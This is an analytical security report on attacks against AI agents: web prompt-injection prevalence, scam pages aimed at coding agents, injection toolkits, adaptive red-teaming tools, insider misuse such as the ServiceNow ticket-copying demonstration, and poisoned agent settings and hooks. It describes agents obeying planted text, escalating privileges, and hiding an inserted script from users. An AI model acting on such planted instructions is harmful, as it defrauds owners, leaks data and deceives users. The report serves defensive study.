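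Social engineering made up 85.2% of the persuasion methods Unit 42 recorded. Another 7.0% used punctuation from code to make the planted text look like part of the program's own data, and 2.1% repeated the order in several languages. About three-quarters of the pages contained a single instruction, so the military-glasses advertisement, with its 24 attempts, is unusual. Unit 42 reported that page in December 2025. As of March 2026, it knew of no ad checker in use that such an attack had fooled.

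### Scams and their missing victims

Security companies have also published individual cases. *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (Sewani, April 2026) describes ten planted instructions that the security company Forcepoint found on live websites. Their apparent aims ranged from payment fraud to deleting files. Sewani writes that every case follows the same sequence and ends with the agent taking a real action, but does not name any agent that did so or identify any victim or loss.

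Several of the ten read like jokes. One is an instruction to write a poem about corn, and another is to insert the word "cows" repeatedly into the summary. Sewani classifies another one as an attempt to steal an API key, a code that lets one program use another company's service. But the same text also tells AI assistants not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking competition, so its author may only have wanted to stop players from cheating.

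The most serious of the ten is the request for a $5,000 PayPal payment. It was on a website that Unit 42 had already listed in March, so adding the companies' cases together would count some of them twice. Sewani takes the repeated wording on different sites as a sign of organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues found far more repetition but no evidence of coordination, and people copying a well-known joke would produce much the same pattern.

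Two cases from July 2026 look more deliberate. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a page that poses as documentation for a Python library. The scammer filled it with search terms so that a coding agent looking for help with an error would find it, and used hidden text and metadata to tell the agent that buying a $3.00 developer licence would fix the error. An agent with a payment tool can pay by card or in cryptocurrency (about 0.0012 ether). After a cryptocurrency payment, the page produces a fake licence key so that the purchase appears to have worked.

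Zscaler traced the page to a GitHub account with ten repositories that link to similar sites, including the running-shoe page from Unit 42's list. This is better evidence of a sustained operation than a repeated phrase would be. The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the amount the page requests, and Zscaler suggests they may come from earlier attacks. The page also shows its payment options to human visitors, so even a payment of the right size wouldn't prove that an agent made it.

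The other case is a site that imitates DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. It contains hidden instructions for models to present the fake address as the official one and rank it first in searches. The page includes no request for payment. The poisoner wants the agent to mislead its owner, who might then trust the fake site.

The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, attributes financial losses to these two campaigns, but Zscaler, whose research the entry summarises, confirms no losses. The only agent payments Zscaler reports were made in its own test environment, without real money.

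### Injection tools for sale

Criminals have begun to advertise software that generates emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages containing planted instructions. Proofpoint, a security company, found these tools on closed criminal forums, with subscriptions starting at about $150 a month. It published the findings in July in *Notes from Underground*, and Underhill (2026) reported them in August in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*.

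The calendar tool puts an instruction in a meeting's description, where it looks like an agenda. Some calendars add invitations automatically, so an assistant may summarise the meeting before the user has accepted or even noticed the invitation. In Proofpoint's example, the instruction is to upload data to the attacker and then delete the instruction itself. Other sellers plan to hide instructions in the image descriptions of online advertisements, which could reach agents through websites the attacker doesn't control.

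Some of the tools may not work. One produces a PDF with the instruction hidden in the file's code, and Proofpoint thinks it debatable whether an agent would process text there. The antivirus programs on VirusTotal, a file-checking service, did not flag the PDF because it contains no malicious software, so antivirus scanning is a poor test for planted instructions.

Proofpoint calls the techniques experimental and has not seen criminals use them regularly or at scale. It suspects that most criminals have little reason to switch while deceiving people still works so well. The prices partly support this. A subscriber who copied the $3 licence scam would need 50 successful payments a month to cover the cheapest subscription, although a thief who could reach a company's financial records would need only one success. The advertisements show that sellers expect to find buyers, but not that anyone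 has used the tools on a victim.

### How often models comply

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether the instructions planted on real pages work. They picked 100 different instructions at random and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four formats, which made 5,200 runs. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 runs (1.6%).

Models followed planted instructions in 3.9% of runs when they received only the page's text, and in 1.1% when they received its HTML code, which can reveal that a passage is hidden. The highest rate was 8%, for small models reading plain text. However, 20.3% of the HTML runs ended in an error because the code was so long, so some of the apparent resistance came from runs that never finished.

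In six runs, a model pointed out the planted instruction but still followed it, for example by switching to German.

Together, the two results from Khodayari and colleagues give a rough estimate of everyday exposure. If one page in 124,000 carries an instruction and models follow 1.6% of them, an agent reading pages at random would follow one about once in every eight million pages, usually producing nonsense. This estimate doesn't cover attackers who target particular agents. The licence scammer chose search terms that would bring in coding agents with a particular problem, and an attacker with the shop's email address doesn't need to wait for an agent to visit a page.

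Zscaler tested its two scam pages on 26 models. Four models (15%) paid for the fake licence: two Llama models from 2024, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The test agent had a payment tool and no spending limit, which is close to the worst configuration an owner could choose. Zscaler reports which models paid but not how often each one did, so the 15% can't be read as the share of attempts that succeed.

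The fake DeBank page fooled two of the 26 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only page provided, and GPT-5.4 accepted it when it came with other sources that didn't include the real site. No model accepted it when Zscaler also provided the official site. A business can give its agent the same help by storing the correct addresses of the services it uses.

At the other extreme, a hidden instruction worked every time in a Forcepoint experiment from August 2026. Gibney, in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, hid the instruction in an email and gave it to a single summariser that deliberately had no safeguards. The result is a fair warning about unprotected systems, but a test of one such program can't give a general success rate.

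### Fixed and adaptive attackers

A fixed attacker writes an instruction once and leaves it unchanged, as most site owners in the Common Crawl studies seem to have done. An adaptive attacker checks whether an attempt worked, rewrites it and tries again. Developers can collect fixed instructions and train a model to resist them, so success rates for old attacks fall quickly, but an adaptive attacker keeps looking for instructions the model still follows.

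An adaptive attacker doesn't have to practise on the victim. In the memory attack by Zhang and colleagues, the failed attempts happened on the attacker's own computer, and the victim received only the finished email. A defender watching for a run of failed attempts would not see any.

Developers use adaptive attackers too. They run automated red-teaming tools against an agent, then retrain it on the attacks that worked. He, Wang and Zhang (2026) found in *PIPETTE* that a tool can succeed very often and still be of little use for retraining, because it keeps finding the same few attacks.

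Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes a test of two attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on a small model, Qwen3-4B. Across 560 practice tasks, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then retrained one copy of the model on each collection and tried three new attacks on both copies. The strongest new attack hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in 11.

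With 40 tasks, a gap of eight could be partly due to chance, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups the team tried. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that it has already finished the user's task, it tends to reuse that trick across tasks. Both tools check for variety, but only by measuring differences in wording, and RL-Hammer could pass the check by changing capitalization. When a company announces that its agent has resisted thousands of attacks, customers should therefore ask how many different techniques those attacks used.

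PIPETTE, the system He and colleagues built in response, gives the attacking tool an extra reward for finding a new technique. The agent also learns to check whether each action serves the user's request before taking it. According to Zorz, standard attacks then succeeded in fewer than 0.5% of attempts on the AgentDojo benchmark. Attackers that kept rewriting their instructions for about 250 tries succeeded on up to four of 40 tasks.

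The first percentage is the share of attempts that succeed, while the second is the share of tasks on which at least one of many attempts succeeds. The researchers also picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks had succeeded on them against the unprotected model, so the figures don't show that an adaptive attacker's average attempt is 20 times as effective. Because a determined thief won't stop after one email, the second figure is still more useful to a shop owner.

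Studies are easier to compare when researchers change one condition at a time and say how the attacker adapts. If an experiment changes both the model and the number of tries, nobody can tell which caused a difference in the results. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) takes this approach with an adaptive method that isolates variables, based on a study of 14 models.

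### What repeated attempts add up to

Suppose someone emails planted instructions to the kitchen shop's agent several times, and each email has a 1% chance of producing a refund. The chance that at least one email works is 1 minus the chance that they all fail.

If s is the chance of success on each attempt, the chance of failure is 1 − s. When the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect or predict the result of another, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − s)^k. So:

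chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − s)^k

If each email has a 1% chance of success (s = 0.01) and the attacker sends 100 emails (k = 100), the chance that every email fails is 0.99^100, or about 0.37, so the attacker has a 63% chance of getting at least one refund. With 69 emails, the chance is about 50%.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
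| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 8% | 57% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Given these figures, a defence that stops 99% of attacks may still be inadequate for an agent that anyone can email for free. However, the figures depend on the assumption that attempts are independent, and real attempts rarely are.

One reason is that agents differ. Suppose 100 shops each use an agent, and one agent always obeys a certain instruction while the other 99 never do. The average success rate is 1%. An attacker who picks one shop at random and sends it the same email 100 times has a 1% chance of success, not the 63% the formula gives, because 99 of the agents would refuse every time. An attacker who sends one email to each shop is certain to succeed once.

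Real differences are less extreme, but they have the same effect. If half the shops had a success rate of 2% and the other half zero, 100 attempts on a randomly chosen shop would have about a 43% chance of succeeding at least once. Whenever rates vary between targets, using the average rate in the formula overstates the chance that repeated attempts on a single target will succeed. In Zscaler's results, four models paid and 22 didn't, which suggests that rates vary considerably.

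Attempts also resemble one another. If a model has learned to reject any claim that the task is already finished, 50 rewordings of that claim may all fail for the same reason and count as little more than one attempt. The PIPETTE results fit this explanation. At a 0.5% success rate, 250 independent attempts would break about 71% of tasks, but the attackers broke 10% at most. Part of the gap may have other causes, since the true rate was below 0.5% and the two tests used different attacks.

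An attacker who finds out why the first 50 emails failed may write a much better 51st, so the success rate climbs with further attempts and a figure based on the early emails will be too low. The shop can lower the rate again by blocking the sender or tightening the refund rule after the first suspicious message, but it needs someone reading the logs to notice that message.

The risks to different owners are also linked, because many agents run on the same few models. An instruction that fails against a popular product will probably fail for most of its users, but if one works, the attacker can send it to all of them before the developer responds. A low average success rate can therefore mean long periods with no losses, followed by many in the same week.

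## How insiders misuse an agent

An insider can often instruct an agent openly, because the agent is there to serve the organisation's staff, whereas an environment poisoner relies on the model mistaking planted text for an instruction.

### Three positions inside an organisation

An insider's options depend mainly on whether they can change the agent. The kitchen shop's administrator can rewrite the support agent's standing instructions, raise its refund limit or switch off its logs, and each change affects every later email until someone notices. A developer can also remove checks from the software around the model. An outsider can do these things only after stealing a login or finding settings the owner left exposed.

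An ordinary employee can't change the agent, but can make requests and edit some of the records it relies on. The agent has more reason to treat an employee's request as legitimate than a customer's. Employees also know how the business works, so they can, for example, request a refund that nobody is likely to check.

Someone hired under a false identity gets whatever powers the job carries. Verizon's annual study of data breaches, the *2026 DBIR* (2026), describes North Korean workers who use stolen identities to get remote jobs, mostly in programming and data engineering. Some have moved into AI-focused jobs, where they could maintain an employer's agents. An employer who discovers the deception may have only a stolen name to investigate.

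*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a review of attacks on agents, defines an insider as someone with direct access to an agent's configuration, instructions, secrets or document collection. An insider could switch off logging to make a later theft easier. The definition fits administrators and developers but leaves out employees who can only ask the agent questions.

### The confused deputy

Suppose the shop gives its staff a second agent, which answers questions about shifts and holidays. The agent reads the personnel database through its own account, which can open every record, including pay. A warehouse worker who isn't allowed to see pay records wants to know what her supervisor earns.

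1. The worker logs in to the agent and asks. If she opened the database herself, it would reject her request.
2. The model outputs a request for the supervisor's record.
3. The surrounding software sends that request to the database under the agent's account, without the worker's name.
4. The database checks whether the agent's account may read the record. It may, so the database returns it.
5. The model puts the salary in its reply.

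The worker used no trick and planted no text. The database checked the agent's permission instead of hers. Tallam blames the design of existing authorisation systems, which typically check only the most recent caller in a chain of requests. Document search can fail in the same way. Dehghantanha notes that an agent searching company files without applying access controls may return documents the user has no right to open.

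Running the lookup with the worker's own access rights is a more reliable fix than adding a standing instruction never to reveal pay, because the database would then reject the lookup at step 4. An instruction leaves the decision to the model, and the worker could get around it by asking for the warehouse's total wage bill with and without supervisors, then subtracting.

### The ServiceNow demonstration

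The fix of running an agent with its user's privileges can create an opening when that user has more rights than the person who wrote the text the agent reads. ServiceNow sells software that companies use to run help desks and other internal services, and its Now Assist agents normally run with the privileges of whoever starts the task. AppOmni, a security company, showed how an employee with few rights could exploit this.

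Its researcher, Aaron Costello, created a user who could file help-desk tickets but couldn't read anyone else's. The user filed a ticket whose description contained instructions for any agent reading it to copy the text of a forbidden ticket into this one. An administrator then asked an agent to categorise the new ticket. That agent could only read and summarise tickets, so the software that coordinates Now Assist agents found another that could edit them. The second agent copied the forbidden text into the user's own ticket, where the user could read it.

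In other tests, Costello got an agent to give a malicious user the administrator role and to email data out of the system. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

A check on the requesting user would not have helped, because the requesting user was the administrator. The Hacker News (2025) reported that November that ServiceNow had replied that the system was working as intended and had updated its documentation to explain the risk. The reply has some merit, since running agents with the requester's rights would stop the warehouse worker from seeing her supervisor's pay. The weak point was the handover between agents. Under Tallam's rule that authority can only shrink along a chain, the second agent could have done no more than the first, so the copying would have failed because the first agent couldn't edit tickets.

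Costello's attack was a demonstration rather than a recorded crime. It used an environment poisoner's method, but an attacker would need an account that can file tickets, and in many companies only employees have one. If a company lets customers file tickets, an outsider could try the same attack.

### The change to Grok's instructions

The best-known real case involves Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers users' posts on the social network X. In May 2025, Grok began adding remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa to replies on unrelated subjects. In a statement that VentureBeat printed in full, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the bot's instructions at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and whoever made it had bypassed xAI's review process.

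xAI did not say who made the change or why, though it promised in its statement to stop employees from changing the instructions without review. The Associated Press story in Newsday (2025) attributes the change to an employee. Grok's reply to a user also attributed it to a "rogue employee", but a chatbot's output is not evidence of what happened at its company.

If xAI's account is right, someone misused their position as an administrator or developer. Grok's reply bot is an agent only in a narrow sense, because the reports describe no action other than posting. The known harm was to xAI's reputation and to readers who received misleading replies, and the reports mention no stolen data or money.

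It was also the second such episode that year. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) reports that in February, Grok briefly censored sources that mentioned Musk and Donald Trump spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed that on an employee too, but three months later someone could still change the instructions without approval.

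### Logs that hide the person responsible

If 30 people use the shop's staff agent, the personnel database records all their lookups under the agent's name. An investigator can try to match the time of a lookup with the agent's conversation log, if the shop keeps one, but several people may have been using the agent then. Recording which user made each request is better, but in the ServiceNow demonstration that record would have named the administrator, who had only asked the agent to categorise a ticket. To find the attacker, an investigator would also need to know which ticket the agent had read and who wrote it.

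Sometimes an agent's activity is not logged at all. Pistachio, a company building a product on Microsoft's audit logs, found that if a user asked Microsoft 365 Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it in the reply, the log recorded nothing. A malicious employee could have used this flaw to read documents unnoticed, and users could also trigger it by accident. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*, Microsoft fixed the flaw in August 2025 but reportedly chose not to notify customers.

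The monitoring company Datadog found a logging gap in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, that an insider with editing rights could have exploited. According to Datadog's *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026), an editor could have removed an agent's login requirement, turned off its conversation log and published the new version without creating an audit record. The editor could then have questioned the agent anonymously from outside the company. Microsoft fixed the logging by October 2025, but in later tests two of the four affected events were again missing from the log some of the time. In March 2026, Microsoft said it could not reproduce the problem.

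Researchers found both flaws and reported no attacks that used them. This is less reassuring than usual because such attacks would have left little trace.

### Prosecutions and lawsuits in 2026

Recent court cases show that insiders target technology companies, but the accusations don't involve steering an employer's agent. In October 2026, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of trying to intercept conversations. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the company had found a device plugged into the back of a conference-room television. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. Researchers cited in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) see the case as a reason for tighter controls on what employees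 can access, which are sensible but wouldn't stop someone from hiding a microphone.

The same month, US authorities charged 14 people over a North Korean remote-work scheme and raided dozens of "laptop farms" in Texas, where accomplices keep employers' laptops running so that a worker abroad appears to be in the country. *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (Otto, 2026) puts the proceeds at $3 million from 70 employers, or about $43,000 per employer, which looks more like wages than theft.

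HR Dive describes an earlier scheme in which false hires accessed source code and restricted data, including some from a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. IC3's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (July 2026) calls such workers an insider threat. The law firm Baker McKenzie lists the theft of data and cryptocurrency among the dangers in the alert.

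Insiders can also use AI to help them. Law360's *App Says Ex-Engineer Stole Secrets, Used AI To Plan Move* covers a lawsuit in which the hospitality company Dorsia alleges that a former engineer used a company-paid Claude account to plan a move to a rival. Dorsia also alleges that the engineer ignored the chatbot's warnings against taking confidential information. If this is true, the engineer misused Claude without anyone attacking it.

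### How common malicious insiders are, and what they want

Insiders were involved in 12% of the breaches Verizon analysed for its 2026 study, but that figure includes honest mistakes. Employees deliberately misused their access in 766 of 22,625 breaches, or 3.4%. The most common motive was convenience, so not all of this misuse was malicious.

| Motive | Share of misuse breaches | How it might look with the shop's agents |
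|---|---|---|
| Convenience | 60% | An employee has the agent send customer records to a personal email address to work from home |
| Money | 33% | An employee gets refunds for friends, or copies the customer list for a new employer |
| Espionage | 4% | An employee collects supplier contracts for a competitor |
| Grudge | 4% | An administrator facing dismissal rewrites the instructions so that the agent insults customers |
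| Fun | 2% | An employee makes the agent send absurd replies |
| Other | 2% | |

The motive shares add up to 105%, so some breaches evidently had more than one motive. Excluding the convenience cases leaves between 300 and 350 breaches, or about 1.4% of the total. This figure is rough because Verizon could identify the culprit's type of job in only 89 misuse breaches, and the motive data may also come from a small sample.

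Ideology is not on the list, although it may explain some of the "other" cases. It is a natural guess for the Grok change, which had political content, but the known facts would also fit a prank or a badly judged experiment.

An outsider can also recruit or blackmail an employee to gain their access without stealing a login. Verizon describes spies who use fake recruitment to get inside information. It also cites data from almost 270,000 work computers, on which about one employee in 500 had opened material that could expose them to blackmail. The data don't show that anyone blackmailed these employees.

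None of these figures measures attacks on agents. Verizon's misuse count doesn't separate cases that involved an agent, and it covers confirmed data disclosures, so it would leave out a fraudulent refund. The study discusses attackers who use AI to write malware and staff who put company data into outside AI services, but neither is an attack on a company's agent. Verizon also classes former employees as external, so a dismissed administrator whose login still works would not count as an insider.

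The executive summary of Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) shows misuse falling from 8% of breaches in 2024 to 7% in 2025 and 3% in 2026. A share can fall because outsiders cause more breaches, and the 2026 study covered more breaches than any before it. Verizon attributes part of the decline to changes in which organisations contribute data and how well they detect insiders. An employee who works through an agent may be especially hard to detect, so the low figure may understate the risk to a company that has just given agents to all its staff.

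### Whether an agent is itself an insider

TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* presents the ServiceNow demonstration as a case of "malicious insider AI". The comparison is useful because an agent, like an employee, has a valid account and works behind the company's outer defences, and its harmful actions can look routine. Security teams already limit what each employee can reach and watch for unusual activity, and they should do the same with agents.

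But the comparison with an employee is misleading about intent. An employee who steals data has decided to do so, and an employer can look for a motive or deter others by threatening dismissal and prosecution. The agents in the ServiceNow test had no such motive. They processed the text of a ticket whose author had chosen the target. Deterrence doesn't work on an agent in that position, and replacing it with an identical copy would change nothing.

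Calling a hijacked agent a "malicious AI" also hides who is responsible. When an attacker breaks in through a business partner, such as a supplier, Verizon's classification counts the partner as responsible only if it started the incident. By the same reasoning, the person who planted the text that hijacked the agent is the attacker, and the agent is the route. ServiceNow chose the defaults that let agents call on one another, and its customers decided which tools could run without approval. If the incident report blames the AI, those decisions may escape review.

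### Defences against insiders

Review by a second person is the main protection against misuse by administrators and developers. xAI already had such a process, so a written rule is not enough. The software should load an agent's instructions only from a copy that someone other than the author has approved. xAI also promised to publish Grok's instructions and monitor its replies around the clock. Publication lets outsiders spot a suspicious change, provided the published text is the text in use. Monitoring can only shorten an incident that has already begun.

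A shop with one administrator can't arrange a full review, but it can have every change sent automatically to the owner. Review also works only if the reviewer is honest. Two people hired under false identities on the same team could approve each other's work, which is one reason Verizon advises verifying identity at several points during hiring.

Ordinary employees can misuse an agent without changing it, so reviewing changes won't stop them. Checking the requesting user's access will stop the warehouse worker, as long as ordinary code does this before the model sees the record. For cases like ServiceNow's, AppOmni recommends putting agents in separate teams so that harmless ones can't call on powerful ones, and requiring a user's approval before an agent edits records or sends email. AppOmni sells a monitoring product for these agents, but neither measure requires it.

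Tallam adds a check based on what the agent has already done. For example, an agent that has read confidential records could lose the ability to send external messages for the rest of the session, even though its owner normally permits both actions.

Access checks can't stop employees from abusing rights they have. For example, a shop's support worker who marks an unreturned grinder as returned is allowed to edit that record. The shop can reduce this risk by letting only warehouse staff record returns and only support staff request refunds, so that this fraud needs two people.

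After that, the shop depends on its logs. Each entry should identify the person who made the request, every agent that handled it, the outside text those agents had read and the account they used. The shop should store the log where the people who edit the agent can't alter it. Verizon recommends reviewing the recent activity of anyone with access to sensitive data who resigns or loses their job, a simple step that has caught many of the breaches in its dataset. If the log identifies only the agent, that review will miss everything the employee did through the agent.

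## How configuration abusers change or exploit an agent's settings

A configuration abuser gains an administrator's power to rewrite an agent's instructions, but without authorization, by slipping a line into a settings file, supplying an add-on or finding an unsecured control panel. Most of the published cases involve coding agents, whose settings are ordinary files that developers share.

### What configuration contains

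*Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, by the AI security testing company Mindgard, lists the settings that coding agents load from a project. Other agents have similar settings, and most would help someone get money from the kitchen shop.

| Setting | What it does | What a hostile version could do |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | Enter the context at the start of every session | Drop the rule that refunds require a return |
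| Knowledge sources | Supply documents or records that the agent consults | Substitute a forged returns policy |
| Tools and add-ons | List the programs that the agent starts or connects to | Start the attacker's program beside the real ones |
| Hooks | Run set commands at set moments, such as the start of a session | Run the attacker's command before anyone types a word |
| Permissions | Fix which actions need a person's approval | Remove the approval step for large refunds |
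| Connection settings | Fix the addresses and other values that the software uses | Send the agent's traffic through the attacker's server |

The first two work through the model, so they fail unless the model acts on them. The other four take effect in the ordinary software around it. If a settings file contains a hook, the software runs the hook's command whenever it is triggered, and training the model can't prevent that.

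### Why a hostile setting is worse than a hostile web page

The software around a model labels each part of the context with a role, and developers train models to favour the higher role when two instructions conflict. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI's five roles from highest to lowest as system, developer, user, assistant and tool. A web page arrives as tool output, the lowest of these roles. Makers differ in the role they give to other sources, but according to Mindgard, coding agents put a project's instruction files into the system prompt, the text that defines how the agent behaves. Training a model to favour higher roles therefore helps it ignore a command on a web page but makes it more likely to obey the same command in a settings file.

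A changed setting also persists across sessions, whereas text from a web page disappears from the context when the session ends, unless the agent saves it. A project's instruction file loads every time the agent starts work in that project, and one in the user's home folder loads in every project. If the kitchen shop runs its support agent and its staff agent from one shared file, a hostile line in that file changes both agents.

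An attacker who can only write web pages may try to gain these advantages by getting the agent to copy text from a page to a more trusted location. Li and colleagues built such attacks against 12 agents, including Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw, and succeeded against all of them. They found 282 sources of context in these agents that such attacks could exploit, including folder names. The makers of Codex and Gemini CLI have since released versions meant to reduce the danger.

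MITRE added technique AML.T0081, changing an agent's configuration, to ATLAS in September 2025. A companion technique, AML.T0084, covers finding out what the configuration contains. An attacker can open a control panel, read a settings file or ask the agent which tools it has. The attacker may also learn what data the agent can reach and which events trigger it, such as an incoming email.

MITRE graded both techniques as Demonstrated in its July 2026 release. That grade now looks too low for AML.T0081, because malware has been adding commands to real developers' agent settings.

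Data on how often such attacks succeed are scarce. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies and closely examined the 22 that had published their test materials. The experiments in those 22 focus on prompts, memory and tools, and cover persistent threats less. A success rate would mean little for a hook, because the software runs the hook's command every time.

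### Settings that arrive with a project

A developer who downloads a shared project gets its agent settings along with the code, so that everyone on the team works with the same tools. Anyone who can change the project's files can therefore change the settings. An outsider can also try by submitting a pull request, a proposed change that takes effect if a project member accepts it.

*New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) describes an attack called the Rules File Backdoor. A rules file gives a coding agent a team's standards and preferred methods. Researchers at Pillar Security wrote one that looked like ordinary advice about web pages but also contained instructions in invisible characters. When they asked Cursor's agent for a simple web page, it added a script from a site under the attacker's control and did not mention the script in its reply. It did this because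 the hidden text presented the script as a security requirement and instructed the agent not to mention it. The method also worked on GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant.

Karliner reports no victims. The attack could reach many developers because they copy rules files from public collections, and the hidden text often survives when someone copies a whole project to start another. In May 2025 GitHub began displaying a warning on files that contain hidden text. The warning doesn't help with a bad rule written in visible text, such as an instruction to prefer weak encryption.

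Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps some of its settings inside the project. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes how researchers at the security company Check Point used those settings to attack the person opening the project. They began with a hook that opened the computer's calculator, a harmless stand-in for malware. Claude Code displayed a prompt that asked whether they trusted the folder and mentioned running files "with your permission". They clicked yes, and the calculator opened without another prompt, although Claude Code normally asks before it runs a command. Anthropic responded in August 2025 with a clearer warning.

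The next flaw involved an MCP server, a program that offers tools or data to agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. A project could list such a server and also approve it on the user's behalf. This time the calculator opened before the user could answer the trust question, which made the warning irrelevant. Anthropic fixed that flaw in September 2025. In December it fixed a third, which let a project capture the user's API key by redirecting Claude Code's traffic, again before the user had answered.

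Anyone who opened a hostile project in an unpatched version was at risk, but the researchers describe no real attack. In November 2026, OffSeq's flaw-tracking entry *Caught in the Hook* still listed the MCP flaw (CVE-2025-59536) as not known to be exploited.

Cursor asked users to approve each MCP server once, and after that it checked only the server's name, not its command. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) showed in *CVE-2025-54136* that an attacker with access to a shared project could add a harmless server, wait for a colleague to approve it and then swap the command. The new command ran every time the colleague opened the project. Check Point reported the flaw to Cursor on 16 July 2025, and after an update on 29 July, Cursor asked for approval again following any change, even an added space. According to Tenable, a security company, nobody had exploited the flaw before its disclosure.

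Criminals have since used the same method. Mini Shai-Hulud is a worm, a program that spreads itself, that moves through npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Tenable reports that the worm and a variant called Miasma search a developer's home folder for agent settings and add a command that runs at the start of every session. Sonar's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents* reports that each time Claude Code opens an infected project, the command runs a program that searches more than 130 places for credentials and shows nothing on the screen.

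One wave began on 4 August 2026, when someone took over the GitHub account behind keyv, a family of JavaScript packages. WorkOS's *The npm worm that installs itself into your coding agent* (2026) reports that the worm added five files to every project branch (parallel version) it could reach. The files included settings for Claude Code and the code editor VS Code, so opening the project was enough to run the worm.

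Microsoft counted more than 400 affected packages, which measures the worm's spread, not the number of agents that ran it. The malware usually starts when someone installs a package, with no agent involved. But it also adds a hook to the agent's settings, so a developer who deletes the bad package and leaves the hook in place will run the malware again the next time they use the agent. Clean-up therefore has to include the agent's settings.

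Other attackers persuade developers to open a malicious project. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) cites a campaign in which fake recruiters got job candidates to download and trust such projects. The projects ran their code through VS Code, without an agent, but the same trick would work just as well on someone who opens the project in Claude Code.

### Add-ons that are hostile or become so

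A malicious add-on can do harm through its description, which the model reads, or its code, which the computer runs. The description affects the model even if the owner never uses the add-on. Li and colleagues explain that agents load the name and short description of every installed skill (a file of instructions for a particular kind of task) and fetch the rest of a skill only when they decide to use it.

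In July 2025, an attacker compromised Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant that people install as a VS Code extension. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that an access token in the extension's build system had wider rights than it needed. The attacker used the token to add code to the extension's public repository, and the release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0. Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised* (2025) describes commands intended to delete users' files and cloud resources.

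The commands never ran because the attacker had made a syntax error. AWS found the problem while investigating a related security issue and concluded that the code had changed nothing in customers' systems. It cancelled the token, withdrew the version and released 1.85.0. It does not say how many people had installed the bad version. The case was a real attempt with no confirmed harm, but a more careful attacker would have got through.

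Other add-ons are hostile from the start. Datadog Security Labs found a malicious skill called Clawsights in circulation, posing as a leaderboard for Claude Code users. A skill can contain commands that run while the software prepares the text for the model. Datadog Security Labs showed that these run before the model sees the skill, so even a model trained to recognise malicious instructions cannot refuse them. It also cites three malicious npm packages that installed Claude Code hooks, so an ordinary software package can alter an agent without being presented as an add-on.

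OpenClaw makes this problem worse because it can search public collections such as ClawHub for skills with little human involvement. Li and colleagues note that such collections often lack strong vetting and that independent auditors have found dozens of vulnerabilities in community-made tools and skills. Some of these may be honest programming mistakes, so the figure doesn't show how many skills are malicious.

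The installation prompt can also mislead users. *TrustFall*, Utevsky's report from the security company Adversa AI, mentions an attack on Cursor called DeepJack, in which a link opens Cursor's own window for installing an MCP server. The command in the window is so long that part of it scrolls out of sight, so a careful user could read everything on the screen and still approve something dangerous.

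### Agents left open or given too much

Some owners leave their agent's control panel open, so an attacker doesn't need to break in. In January 2026, a researcher found hundreds of open OpenClaw control panels. The finding shows that the panels were exposed, but not that their owners lost anything.

Suppose the kitchen shop's panel is open in the same way. A visitor can read that the agent refunds up to $200 by itself, that it checks the customer database first and that it starts work when an email arrives. AML.T0084 describes this kind of discovery, and the visitor can use it to decide what to email the agent. If the panel also accepts changes, the visitor can rewrite the refund rules. A login would stop visitors from reading or changing the settings, but they could still ask the agent about its tools, so the shop should assume that attackers know what its agent can do.

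Excessive permissions are most dangerous when an agent works unattended. Many software teams have an agent check each proposed change on a temporary computer. Utevsky found that Claude Code skips the trust question in these runs because nobody is there to answer it. Utevsky also found that Anthropic's official component for running Claude Code on GitHub automatically enables the project's MCP servers. A stranger can therefore submit a pull request that defines a server, and the team's computer will start it. In a test on Adversa's own repository, a planted secret reached an outside address seconds after the run began.

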